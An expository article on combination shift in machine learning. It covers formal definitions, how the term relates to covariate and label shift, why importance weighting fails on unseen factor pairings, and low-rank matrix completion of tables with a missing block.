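# Combination shift in machine learning: predicting on unseen pairings of familiar factors

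## What combination shift is

Combination shift occurs when the data a machine-learning model receives in use has only properties found in its training data, but some of them appear together for the first time. For example, a model that reads coloured digits may have been trained on red twos, green zeros and green ones, and then receive a green two. Combination shift also occurs when a robot that has handled heavy boxes and light cylinders must lift a heavy cylinder, or when a medical model trained on records of old patients and diabetic patients, but no old diabetic patients, receives the record of one. Such a model can pass every check on data like its training data and still fail on the new combinations, because the checks don't include them.

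In the grid below, each row is a colour, each column is a digit, and each cell stands for all images of that digit in that colour.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| **green** | seen | seen | missing | missing |
| **blue** | seen | missing | seen | missing |

Training images fill eight of the twelve cells, but once the model is in use, its inputs come from all twelve. Every row and column contains some training images, so none of the colours or digits is new.

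### The formal definition

A *factor* is a property that varies across examples, taking one of several values in each. The grid has two factors, colour with three values and digit with four. A *combination* is one value for each factor, such as (green, 2). Each cell of the grid is a combination, which some papers call a group. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values or combinations to which it gives non-zero probability. The *marginal support* of a factor contains every value that occurs, regardless of what it is paired with. In training, the marginal support of colour is red, green and blue. The *joint support* contains the combinations that occur, which in training are the eight filled cells. Pairing every colour in its marginal support with every digit in its marginal support gives twelve combinations, four of which do not occur in training.

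Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, state the definition for any number of factors. Let $x$ be the input (the image), $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_m)$ its combination, $p$ the training distribution and $q$ the distribution in use. Let $\mathcal{Z}_i^{\text{train}}$ be the marginal support of factor $i$ in training, and let $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}}$ be the joint supports in training and in use. The product of the training marginals is

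$$\mathcal{Z}^{\times} = \{\, (z_1, \ldots, z_m) : z_i \in \mathcal{Z}_i^{\text{train}} \ \text{for every factor } i \,\}.$$

Combination shift then requires that

$$\mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{Z}^{\times}, \qquad \mathcal{Z}^{\text{test}} \not\subseteq \mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}, \qquad p(x \mid z) = q(x \mid z) \ \text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}^{\times}.$$

The condition on $\mathcal{Z}^{\times}$ rules out new values, and the condition on $\mathcal{Z}^{\text{train}}$ requires at least one new combination. The equation means the process that turns a combination into an input does not change.

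Training data cannot confirm that equation for a missing cell, since there are no green twos to compare with, so the equation is a claim about the process that produces the images. It also does not determine what a green two looks like. One process might draw ordinary twos in green ink. A second process might be identical except that it mirrors green twos. Both processes stay fixed between training and use, and both yield the same training images. Predicting the missing cell therefore requires a further assumption about how the factors combine.

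### The names, and where the definitions differ

The names date from 2022 and 2023. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, introduced "combination shift" for classifiers trained on every label and every domain (a source or style of data, such as a colour in the grid) but not every pairing of the two. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Triplet*, used "compositional shifts" for a benchmark where a model names the action performed on an object by comparing images from before and after it. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) used "combinatorial distribution shift" in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*. Mahajan and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues for "compositional shift", and the phrase is still used. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) uses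 "compositional distribution shifts" for a test in which a model must recognise a drawer being opened after training on doors being opened and drawers being closed.

These works define combination shift in slightly different ways. Zhang, Simchowitz, Mahajan and their colleagues allow the test data to include familiar combinations alongside new ones, and Zhang and colleagues treat test data with only new combinations as an extreme case. Liu and colleagues require the test data to contain only new combinations, as do Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, where "compositional generalization" is the ability to cope with the shift. The definition affects how to read a score. A model that is always right on the eight seen cells and always wrong on the four missing ones scores 67% if the test is spread evenly over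 the whole grid, and zero if the test contains only the missing cells.

(The formula in *Causal Triplet* is stricter than its authors can have intended. It asks for identical object sets in training and test, but also for no overlap between the full products of actions and objects, which is possible only if the two sides share no action at all. The surrounding text makes clear that they mean the pairs that actually occur.)

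Definitions also differ on which factors count. Camposampiero and colleagues count only factors that bear on the task. If the task is only to name the digit, colour does not count, so a green two is not a new combination. It becomes one if the model must also name the colour. Zhang and Mahajan and their colleagues count nuisance factors such as colour in either case. Much of the practical interest is in these factors, because a background or colour that should not affect a prediction often does.

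Papers differ in what they assume stays fixed between training and use. Mahajan and colleagues fix the distribution of inputs given the combination, while Camposampiero and colleagues fix the rules that produce both inputs and labels. Liu and colleagues assume that an action keeps its effect on the property it changes, but the frequencies of objects and actions may vary. Zhang and colleagues define their problem only in terms of the supports. In Simchowitz and colleagues' setting, the inputs are the factors themselves rather than images generated from them. The model receives a pair and predicts a number, as if filling in a table, and the expected number for each pair is the same in training and in use.

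### Neighbouring kinds of shift

Several other changes between training and use have established names. In each example below, the model identifies the digit. The training data covers all twelve cells except in the examples of domain shift and combination shift.

| Shift | Definition | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs changes, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. | The share of red images falls from 80% to 20%, equally for every digit. |
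| Label shift | The frequencies of labels change, while the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same. | Threes become five times as common, in the same mix of colours and handwriting. |
| Concept shift | The probability of a label given the input changes. | Annotators start to record green digits as negative numbers, so an image that had the label 1 now has the label −1. |
| Domain shift | The data in use come from a domain that never occurred in training. | Yellow digits arrive, which adds a fourth row. |
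| Subpopulation shift | All combinations occur in training, but their frequencies change. | Blue threes make up 1% of training images and 20% of images in use. |
| Combination shift | All values occur in training, but some combinations do not. | Green twos arrive. |

The categories overlap, because the examples of covariate shift and label shift also change how often each cell occurs, which makes them subpopulation shifts too. For combination shift, the important distinction is between a rare cell and an empty one. Reweighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, can count each blue three twenty times if blue threes are rare, but it fails when green twos are absent because there are no examples to reweight.

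Benchmarks for subpopulation shift therefore do not measure combination shift. Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird images, contains waterbirds and landbirds on both water and land backgrounds, in very unequal numbers. To test unseen combinations with it, Mahajan and colleagues had to remove one of the four groups from the training data and keep it in the test set.

### An unseen value and an unseen pairing

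Under domain shift, the training data don't show how the new value affects an input. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to expect a model to handle such a value, and ask whether anyone could understand art after seeing only photographs. They conjecture that several algorithms for domain shift have not clearly beaten ordinary training partly because the goal is so ambitious. Combination shift is less demanding. To recognize a green two, a model can learn what green looks like from green zeros and ones, and what a two looks like from red and blue twos.

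That does not make combination shift the easier problem in every respect. When some combinations are missing from the training data, the factors become correlated. In the grid, every green training image is a zero or a one, so a model can use colour as a clue to the digit, and that clue fails on green twos. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of failure on simulated images of single objects. A standard network named the action correctly in 96% of tests with familiar action–object pairs and in 36% with unseen pairs. In a separate split of the data, its accuracy fell from 94% to 48% when the object classes were entirely unseen. The margins on the two low figures (±13 and ±8 points) are too wide to rank the two problems, but unseen pairings were plainly no easier. The researchers then froze the network trained on the split by pairs and trained a second classifier to predict the object from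 its internal representation of the action. This classifier was correct about 87% of the time, so the representation also carried a great deal of information about the object.

With three or more factors, a test combination can be new to different degrees. Camposampiero and colleagues measure this by counting the task-relevant values it shares with its nearest neighbour in training. For example, if training included small red cubes but no small blue cubes, a small blue cube shares two values with its nearest neighbour, size and shape. If training included each of its values but never any two of them together, it shares only one. The count is three if the exact combination appeared in training and zero if none of its values did. Two experiments described as tests of unseen combinations can differ on this measure, so their scores may not be comparable.

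### Recombining features, not objects

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) note in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that "combinatorial generalisation" has no agreed definition, and they distinguish two uses. Combination shift corresponds to the first, in which the objects and their relations stay the same but the features are recombined, as when a model trained on blue circles and red squares is given blue squares. In the second, the set of objects changes, as when a model trained on two stacked blocks is given three.

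Ejaz and Bareinboim study the recombination of objects, which does not fit on a grid with one axis per factor. In their traffic example, suppose that every car in the training scenes obeys at most one signal. The data then cannot show whether a car brakes when any of its signals tells pedestrians to walk or only when an odd number of them do. In a new scene, one car has two signals, both at "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing. The first rule gives a braking probability of 0.8 and the second gives 0.2. This car has one more signal than any car in training, and the grid has no cell for an extra object.

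### Why ordinary training leaves the gap open

Ordinary training picks the model $f$ with the lowest average error on the $N$ training examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of the error between the correct label $y_i$ and the prediction $f(x_i)$. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Mahajan and colleagues split the corresponding expected error by combination:

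$$R(f) = \sum_{z} p(z)\, R(f \mid z).$$

A missing cell has $p(z) = 0$, so errors there don't affect the model's average error on the training distribution. In use, cells are weighted by $q(z)$ instead, and those errors count. Suppose a model errs on 1% of images in each of the 8 seen cells and on 90% in each of the 4 missing ones. Its error on the training distribution is 1%. If the images it sees in use are spread evenly over all 12 cells, its error is $(8 \times 1 + 4 \times 90)/12$, or about 31%.

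The consequence is most severe when the model must predict the whole combination. The best possible predictor for the training distribution gives (green, 2) a probability of zero, however clearly the image shows a green two, because that combination never occurred in training. A model that predicts only the digit can still recognise green twos if it relies on shape, but it may fail if it relies partly on colour. Nothing in ERM favours one over the other as long as both fit the training images. Failure is therefore likely in some grids and not in others. With coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues found that ERM reached about 99% accuracy on the missing cells when training filled 45 of the 50 cells, and 57% when it filled 14.

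### How many combinations there are

With $m$ factors of $d$ values each, there are $d^m$ combinations. Two factors with ten values each give 100 combinations, five give 100,000, and ten give ten billion. A million training images could cover at most one in ten thousand of the combinations in the last case, and in practice they cover far fewer because common combinations repeat.

Covering every value takes far fewer examples than covering every combination. For ten factors with ten values each, ten images are enough if the first image has the first value of every factor, the second image has the second value, and so on. A dataset can easily contain every value many times and still lack nearly all the combinations, without anyone designing it that way. Zhang and colleagues name selection bias, uncontrolled variables and changing environments as causes. In the version of the image benchmark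 NICO++ that Mahajan and colleagues used, some of the 360 groups had no training data even before they removed anything.

A good assumption could greatly reduce how much a model has to learn. If changing the colour has the same effect on every digit, and changing the digit has the same effect in every colour, a model can learn the two kinds of change separately. With five colours and ten digits, it would have at most 15 changes to learn instead of 50. With ten factors of ten values each, it would have about a hundred instead of ten billion.

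## How combination shift differs from covariate shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to work by Shimodaira in 2000, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the standard remedy, importance weighting, to the same work. Green twos that appear only after training may be an extreme case of covariate shift, depending on what the model receives as input, but importance weighting fails on them in either case.

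### Importance weighting

Importance weighting counts each training example more or less heavily, depending on how common its input is in use. With $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the distribution in use, the weight on an input $x$ is the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

When the share of red images falls from 80% in training to 20% in use for every digit, each red training image gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each training image in another colour gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After weighting, red images count for 20% of the training total, the same as their share in use.

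The weighted training error of any model $f$ has the right expected value:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(x)\,\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))\big] &= \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathcal{L}(y, f(x)) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\mathcal{L}(y, f(x)) \\
&= \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,q(y \mid x)\,\mathcal{L}(y, f(x)) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line cancels $p(x)$, and the third uses the covariate shift assumption to replace $p(y \mid x)$ with $q(y \mid x)$. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) The weighted average over a training set is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error in use, meaning it is correct on average over possible training sets.

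The weights depend only on inputs, so the method needs no labels from deployment. It does need the density ratio, which researchers usually have to estimate from samples. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, point out that no unbiased estimator of the weights is known, so the error estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only with the true weights. With estimated weights, it can still approach the correct error as the amount of data grows.

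### The support condition

The $p(x)$ terms cancel only where $p(x)$ is above zero. If an input occurs in use but has zero probability in training, its weight is a positive number divided by zero. No training example contains that input, so the sum over training inputs omits it.

Fang and colleagues consider a general weight on inputs and labels together, $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$. They prove that the weighted error equals the test error for every classifier if the training support covers the test support. Otherwise, the weighted error omits the loss on the part of the test distribution that training does not cover, so it is too low for every classifier, provided that the loss is always positive.

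On the grid of colours and digits, suppose training images are spread evenly over 8 cells and images in use evenly over all 12. Every training image then has weight (1/12)/(1/8) = 2/3. The earlier model, with an error of 1% in the seen cells and about 31% in use, has a weighted training error of about 0.7%, which is even lower than its unweighted error of 1%. The average weight would be 1 if training covered everything that occurs in use, but here it is 2/3 because a third of the images in use come from cells missing from training.

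Underestimating the error doesn't necessarily lead to a bad classifier. Fang and colleagues give the example of an objective that is always half the true error, so the same classifier minimises both. Likewise, a classifier that reads digits by shape alone could minimise both the weighted error and the error in use, but weighting does no more than ordinary training to favour it over one that relies on colour.

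Fang and colleagues illustrated both outcomes with points of two classes in a two-by-two arrangement of squares. The training data came from the two left squares and the test data from all four. In one version of the task, importance weighting found a good boundary between the classes, and in the other it failed completely. All its labelled examples came from the left, so its success depended on whether the boundary learned there also suited the right. This was not combination shift, because a whole column was missing, but importance weighting fails under combination shift for the same reason. The researchers' own method worked in both versions by adding labelled examples from the uncovered region to the training set, and one example per square was enough. Under combination shift, the model has no labelled examples from the missing cells, so this method can't be used until someone collects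 some.

### Rare cells and empty cells

In one sense, an empty cell is the limit of a rare one. If green twos make up 0.1% of training images and one twelfth of images in use, each has a weight of about 83. If they make up only 0.01% of training images, the weight is about 833, and a training set of 10,000 images will contain one green two on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. The weighted error is still unbiased, but only because datasets with no green twos, which understate the error, balance those where one or two images have very large weights. Unbiasedness is therefore of little help to someone who has one dataset.

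When a cell has exactly zero probability in training, the weighted estimate is wrong even on average. More data can't fix this, whereas it eventually fills a cell that is only rare. Theoretical work on extreme density ratios deals with cases where the training probability is small but not zero. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes unbounded ratios as quite common and notes that earlier theory often assumed a bound. An unbounded ratio can still be finite at every input. For example, if inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 in training and on 1 in use, the ratio is $e^{x - 1/2}$, which grows without limit but is finite for every $x$. On a missing cell, the ratio isn't finite because its denominator is zero.

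### When the model receives the factors themselves

A model might predict a patient's risk of a complication from a pair of factors, such as (old, diabetic). If the distribution of pairs changes between training and use but the risk for each pair stays the same, the change meets the definition of covariate shift, even if the training records include no old diabetic patients.

The weights do not help the model predict the missing pair. If the model has a separate parameter for each pair, they do not change its estimates for the seen pairs either, because the best estimate for each pair is that pair's own average, whatever its weight. Weights matter when pairs share parameters, as in a model that adds a contribution for age to a contribution for diabetes. Such a model can also predict the missing pair, but it can do so because it adds the contributions, with or without weights.

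Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, work with inputs of this type. They call the problem covariate shift and assume that the expected output is the sum of one function of each feature. The usual guarantee in this setting is

$$\text{excess error in use} \;\leq\; \nu \times \text{excess error in training},$$

where excess error is the error above the best achievable, and $\nu$ is the largest value of the density ratio over all pairs. When a pair has 0.1% of the training examples and a twelfth of the examples in use, $\nu$ is about 83. An excess error of 0.1% in training could then become 8.3% in use, which would happen if the model were always wrong on that pair and perfect elsewhere. When the pair is absent, $\nu$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

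The researchers aim to improve this guarantee for additive models. One of their examples is a four-legged robot that carries different payloads over different terrains, where one feature may be much simpler to learn than the other. The improved bound multiplies only the error on the simpler feature, which tends to be small, by the ratio for pairs. It multiplies the remaining error by the ratio for the complex feature alone, which can be modest even when some pairs are very rare in training. The main results still require the ratio for pairs to be finite, although the researchers say this condition can be weakened considerably.

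Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang also assume that the best predictor is the same in training and in use, so their setting meets the definition of covariate shift. But they let some pairs be absent from training, so they can't rely on finite weights. Instead, they require training data for three of the four blocks of a table, and a bilinear model (one that multiplies features of the row by features of the column).

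### When an image shows both factors clearly

Much the same holds when the input is an image that clearly shows the colour and the digit. A green two has the label 2 by the same rule as a red two, so the covariate shift definition still seems to fit. Almost every photograph is new pixel by pixel, so support now refers to regions of the space of possible images. If no training image can fall in the region of green twos, the weight there is again infinite.

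The gap is harder to notice in images. One can count the examples in each cell of a table of factors, but with unlabelled images one has to infer the gap from the pixels. Fang and colleagues caution that the usual statistical tests for a change in distribution are not good at showing whether the support has also changed.

The training distribution also neither implies nor contradicts the claim that the rule is unchanged. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the probability of a label given an input is arbitrary outside the training support. This conditional probability is the ratio $p(x, y)/p(x)$, and for a green two both parts are zero, so the probability of the label 2 could be set to one or to zero without changing the training distribution. It is reasonable to say that green twos keep their label, but this is a claim about how people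 label images.

### When the input is ambiguous

Many real inputs are ambiguous. A bird may be half hidden, or a badly written digit could be a two or a seven. The best prediction for such inputs depends partly on which combinations are common, so the covariate shift assumption fails even at inputs that occur both in training and in use.

An example from Mahajan and colleagues makes this exact. Each factor has the value −1 or +1, and an input is a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ in the plane. Points from the combination $z = (z_1, z_2)$ follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $(z_1, z_2)$, with variance 1 in each direction and no correlation:

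$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - z \rVert^2\right).$$

The training data contain three of the four groups in equal shares and none of the fourth, (−1, −1). When the model is used, all four groups appear in equal shares. Every group spreads over the whole plane, so no region is outside the training support.

The input (−1, −1) is the centre of the missing group. Each group's density there depends on the squared distance from its own centre. The table omits the constant $1/2\pi$ because it is common to all four densities and cancels.

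| Group | Squared distance | Relative density at (−1, −1) | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 8 | $e^{-4} \approx 0.0183$ | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| (+1, −1) | 4 | $e^{-2} \approx 0.1353$ | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| (−1, +1) | 4 | $e^{-2} \approx 0.1353$ | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | $e^{0} = 1$ | 0 | 1/4 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first factor is +1 is the density from the two groups with that value, each multiplied by its share, divided by the same sum over all the groups. In training the shares of one third cancel:

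$$p(z_1 = +1 \mid x) = \frac{0.0183 + 0.1353}{0.0183 + 0.1353 + 0.1353} \approx 0.53.$$

In use the shares of one quarter cancel, but the missing group adds 1 to the denominator:

$$q(z_1 = +1 \mid x) = \frac{0.0183 + 0.1353}{0.0183 + 0.1353 + 0.1353 + 1} \approx 0.12.$$

The input and the process that generates points from each group are the same, yet the correct probability falls from 0.53 to 0.12. The change is larger for the combination as a whole, since the probability of (−1, −1) at this input rises from zero in training to 0.78 in use.

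A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly will therefore make many errors. If it picks the more probable value of the first factor, it is wrong on about 54% of points from the missing group, compared with 16% for the best classifier in use. Mahajan and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained ordinary classifiers on simulated data from this example. Their method, which assumes a particular structure, recovered the fourth group.

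Importance weighting on inputs does not correct this, even though every weight is finite. At (−1, −1), the weight $q(x)/p(x)$ is about 3.3 for every training point, whether its first factor is +1 or −1. The proportions therefore stay at 53 to 47, and a flexible model would still learn a probability of 0.53 that the first factor is +1.

A weight that depends on the label as well as the input would work in principle. At the same input, this weight is 0.75 when the first factor is +1 and about 6.3 when it is −1, which changes the probability of +1 from 0.53 to 0.12. But calculating the 6.3 requires the density of the missing group, which the training data do not provide.

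The problem remains even when the groups are far enough apart to leave almost no ambiguity. Suppose the centres are at (±3, ±3) instead. At (−3, −3), the probability in use that the first factor is +1 is practically zero. In training it is almost exactly one half, because the point is equally far from (+3, −3) and (−3, +3), and the group at (+3, +3) contributes next to nothing. Training points hardly ever fall there, so a real model would have to extrapolate, but separating the groups brings the exact training probability no closer to the right answer. Similarly, if there is any chance that a training combination produces an image that clearly looks like a green two, the training label probabilities for that image are well defined, and they can be quite wrong. Mahajan and colleagues assume throughout their theory that every combination can produce every input with some density, however small.

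### The relation to label shift

Under label shift, the distribution of inputs given the label stays fixed, which reverses the covariate shift assumption. The Gaussian example fits this definition if the label is the whole combination. Each group keeps its distribution, and the four frequencies change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The same is true of any combination shift as Mahajan and colleagues define it, because they require $p(x \mid z) = q(x \mid z)$.

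The usual correction for label shift is also useless here, because one group has zero frequency in training. The correction weights each example by its label's frequency in use divided by that label's frequency in training. For the missing group, this means dividing 1/4 by zero. Each of the three seen groups has weight (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4, and weighting every training example by 3/4 doesn't change which model fits best, so the weighted training is equivalent to ordinary training.

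If the label is only the first factor, this isn't label shift, because the distribution of inputs given the label changes. Training points with $z_1 = -1$ all come from the group at (−1, +1), so their average height, $x_2$, is 1. In deployment, half of the points with that label come from (−1, −1), so their average height is 0. The distribution doesn't change for $z_1 = +1$, because both groups with that value were in the training data in equal numbers.

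One can still apply the correction for the first factor alone, since both of its values occur in training. The value −1 occurs in a third of the training points and half of the points in use, so its weight is 1.5, and the weight for +1 is 0.75. At (−1, −1), this lowers the probability of +1 from 0.53 to 0.36, which makes the predicted value correct, but the probability is still three times too high. The correction accounts for −1 being more common in use, but not for where the additional points lie.

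### Should it count as covariate shift?

Researchers disagree about whether combination shift needs its own name. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues treat a change in how two features are paired as covariate shift. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang give a separate name to the case where the training data does not cover some pairs, and so do Mahajan and colleagues.

Calling it covariate shift is accurate when the factors are the inputs. It locates the failure correctly, since the relation between age, diabetes and risk hasn't changed and the model simply lacks data on some patients. It also keeps rare and absent pairs in one framework, so that a theorist can ask how a guarantee deteriorates as a pair becomes scarcer. The drawback is that readers may expect the usual tools for covariate shift to apply. Fang and colleagues avoid this by describing a problem on two levels. The first is which distribution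 changes, such as that of the inputs or that of the labels, and the second is how the two supports overlap. A table with a missing cell is then covariate shift in which the test support extends beyond the training support. (Their four types of overlap don't include the case in which a test contains only new combinations, as the stricter definitions require. The supports then have nothing in common, and every training example has weight zero.)

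Chen and Xia's result weakens the case for the name a little, because it implies that "the labelling rule is unchanged" has no definite meaning on the missing cells. The same problem affects some theoretical guarantees. In 2006 and 2010, Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error in use by the sum of the training error, a measure of how much the inputs differ, and a term for the joint error on both distributions. A later bound replaced the joint error term with the average disagreement between the labelling rules in training and in use. One version averages over the inputs in use, so it needs the training rule to be defined on inputs that never occur in training. Chen and Xia propose pairing inputs from training with nearby inputs from use and comparing the labels of each pair. This gives a definite answer, but on the grid the answer would depend on how distance is measured. If shape counts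 for more than colour, a green 2 might be paired with a red 2, which has the same label. If colour counts for more, it might be paired with a green 1, and the comparison would show a change in the labelling rule even though nobody had changed how they label digits.

The term "combination shift" has two advantages over "covariate shift". It remains correct for ambiguous inputs, where the probability of the label given the input changes and "covariate shift" is therefore wrong. It also implies that every factor value appears in the training data, which a statement about overlapping supports does not. Four scattered missing cells in a grid of colours and digits can leave the same share of inputs uncovered as a missing row, but with the scattered cells the model has still seen every colour and every digit. The disadvantage is that whether the term applies depends on which factors one counts.

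For images, "combination shift" is the safer name, because ambiguity is hard to rule out and the covariate shift assumption may be false without anyone noticing. For tables, either name is defensible if the author also states which pairs are missing.

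## A table with a missing block

The simplest case of combination shift is a table of numbers with one empty cell. Suppose a farmer knows the wheat yield, in tonnes per hectare, of fields with only fertiliser, only irrigation or neither, but has never used both on the same field.

| | no fertiliser | fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| **no irrigation** | 2 | 4 |
| **irrigation** | 3 | ? |

If the two effects add up, fertiliser adds 2 tonnes and irrigation adds 1, so the missing yield is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5. If they multiply, fertiliser doubles the yield and irrigation raises it by half, so the missing yield is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. Both rules reproduce the three known cells exactly. Data from a thousand more fields of the same three kinds would make the estimates in those cells more precise, but would not favour either rule. Whether a rule is additive also depends on the scale, since an additive rule for the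 logarithm of the yield gives 6.

As with the green twos, we can predict the missing cell only by assuming some structure. The three known cells may fit that assumption perfectly even if it is wrong.

### Prediction by inner products

Simchowitz and colleagues, in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study an assumption broad enough to include both rules. Each value of each factor has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and the expected label is the inner product of the two lists. With $a$ for the row value, $b$ for the column value and $y$ for the number to predict,

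$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid a, b] = \langle f(a), g(b) \rangle = \sum_k f_k(a)\, g_k(b).$$

This rule is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each embedding when the other is held fixed. Training searches for embeddings that reproduce the seen labels, so the embeddings don't need to be known in advance.

The multiplicative rule needs only one number per list (1 and 1.5 for the rows, 2 and 4 for the columns). The additive rule needs two, such as (0, 1) and (1, 1) for the rows and (1, 2) and (1, 4) for the columns, whose inner products are 2, 4, 3 and 5. But lists of two numbers can reproduce any two-by-two table, so they allow 5, 6 or 100 in the last cell. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if bilinearity were enough by itself, one could complete a whole table from a single entry.

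The *rank* of a table is the shortest list length that reproduces it exactly. *Matrix completion* fills in a table by assuming that its rank is low. A familiar use is predicting how someone would rate a film from their other ratings and those of other people.

In a larger table, a low rank leaves less freedom. Suppose the farm has tried three levels of each treatment and lacks only the highest level of both:

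| | no fertiliser | some | much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **no irrigation** | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **some** | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| **much** | 6 | 8 | ? |

If the rank is two, the third row must be a weighted sum of the first two, which are not proportional. Only the weights −3 and 4 give 6 and 8 in the first two columns, and in the last column they give −3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 9. An additive rule also gives 9, but this calculation does not require the table to be additive. The four cells in the top-left corner rule out a purely multiplicative table, because 5/3 does not equal 4/2.

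The same calculation works for a whole missing block. Let $M_{11}$, $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$ be the seen blocks (top left, top right and bottom left) and $M_{22}$ the missing one. If $M_{11}$ is invertible and the whole table has the same rank as $M_{11}$, then

$$M_{22} = M_{21}\, M_{11}^{-1}\, M_{12}.$$

This works because each block can be written as $M_{ij} = A_i B_j^\top$, where the rows of $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the embeddings. The right-hand side becomes $A_2 B_1^\top (A_1 B_1^\top)^{-1} A_1 B_2^\top$, which simplifies to $A_2 B_2^\top$. For the two-by-two table of yields, the formula gives 3 × ½ × 4 = 6. This is the multiplicative answer because a top-left block with one cell can have rank at most one.

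### What the seen blocks must contain

Simchowitz and colleagues divide the values of each factor into two groups. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be distributions over the two groups of row values, and $\chi_1$ and $\chi_2$ over the two groups of column values. With $p$ and $q$ again for training and use, the coverage assumption is

$$\rho_i(a)\,\chi_j(b) \le \kappa_{\text{trn}}\, p(a,b) \quad \text{for } (i,j) = (1,1), (1,2), (2,1),$$

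$$q(a,b) \le \kappa_{\text{tst}} \sum_{i,j} \rho_i(a)\,\chi_j(b).$$

The constant $\kappa_{\text{trn}}$ limits how rare a pair from the three seen blocks can be in training. If these blocks are equally large and training is uniform over them, each has a third of the training data and $\kappa_{\text{trn}} = 3$. The constant $\kappa_{\text{tst}}$ keeps the test distribution within the four blocks. Nothing requires training data in block (2,2), and without any, the importance weights there would be infinite.

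Coverage is not enough, as a smaller table shows:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & t \end{bmatrix}$$

The table with rows $(0, 1)$ and $(1, t)$, where $t$ is the missing entry, has determinant $0 \times t - 1 \times 1 = -1$, so its rank is two for every $t$. Any limit on rank that permits the three known cells therefore permits every value in the fourth. One choice of embeddings is $(1, 0)$ and $(t, 1)$ for the rows and $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ for the columns. Measuring $t$ requires pairing the second row with a column whose first coordinate is not zero. Only the second column has one, and its pairing with the second row is the missing cell.

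The change-of-covariance assumption excludes tables like this. For every direction $v$ in the space of embeddings, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho_2}\langle v, f(a)\rangle^2 \le \kappa_{\text{cov}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho_1}\langle v, f(a)\rangle^2,$$

and the same for $g$ with $\chi_2$ and $\chi_1$. In words, any direction that matters for the second group of values must also be present in the first group, and not much more faintly. For a table of exactly low rank, this means that the top-left block must have the full rank of the table.

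In the table with 0, 1 and 1, the problem is visible in the known cells, because the top-left block has rank zero and its neighbours have rank one. In another example from Simchowitz and colleagues, the known cells don't show the problem. Every embedding has 1 as its first coordinate, and its second coordinate is 0 in the first group and $c$ in the second. The table contains 1 in the three seen blocks and $1 + c^2$ in the missing one. A model that always predicts 1 fits the training data perfectly and is wrong by $c^2$ in every missing cell. Two families of drugs could behave like this if only the newer members of each have the property that makes them interact, and nobody has yet combined two newer ones.

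Similar conditions apply to gaps of other shapes. *Uniqueness of Low Rank Matrix Completion and Schur Complement* (2022) proves that when the missing cells form a staircase, the blocks at the corners of the steps alone determine whether the table has a unique completion of a given rank.

### Why a missing block is harder than scattered gaps

Suppose a table has 100 rows and 100 columns, and a quarter of its cells are missing. If the gaps are random, each row has about 75 known cells, and any two rows both have known cells in about 56 columns. The average error on the known cells is then a fair estimate of the error on the missing ones, provided the model has not memorised the data. If the gaps instead form a 50-by-50 block, half of the rows have no known cells in half of the columns, and the error on the known cells is no longer a reliable estimate of the error on the missing ones.

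Many methods for tables with non-random gaps estimate the probability that each cell was observed and correct for it. Like importance weighting, they have no guarantee for cells whose probability is zero. *Exact Error in Matrix Completion* (2024) analyses approximately low-rank tables with a missing block and finds that the standard methods of analysis do not apply to them.

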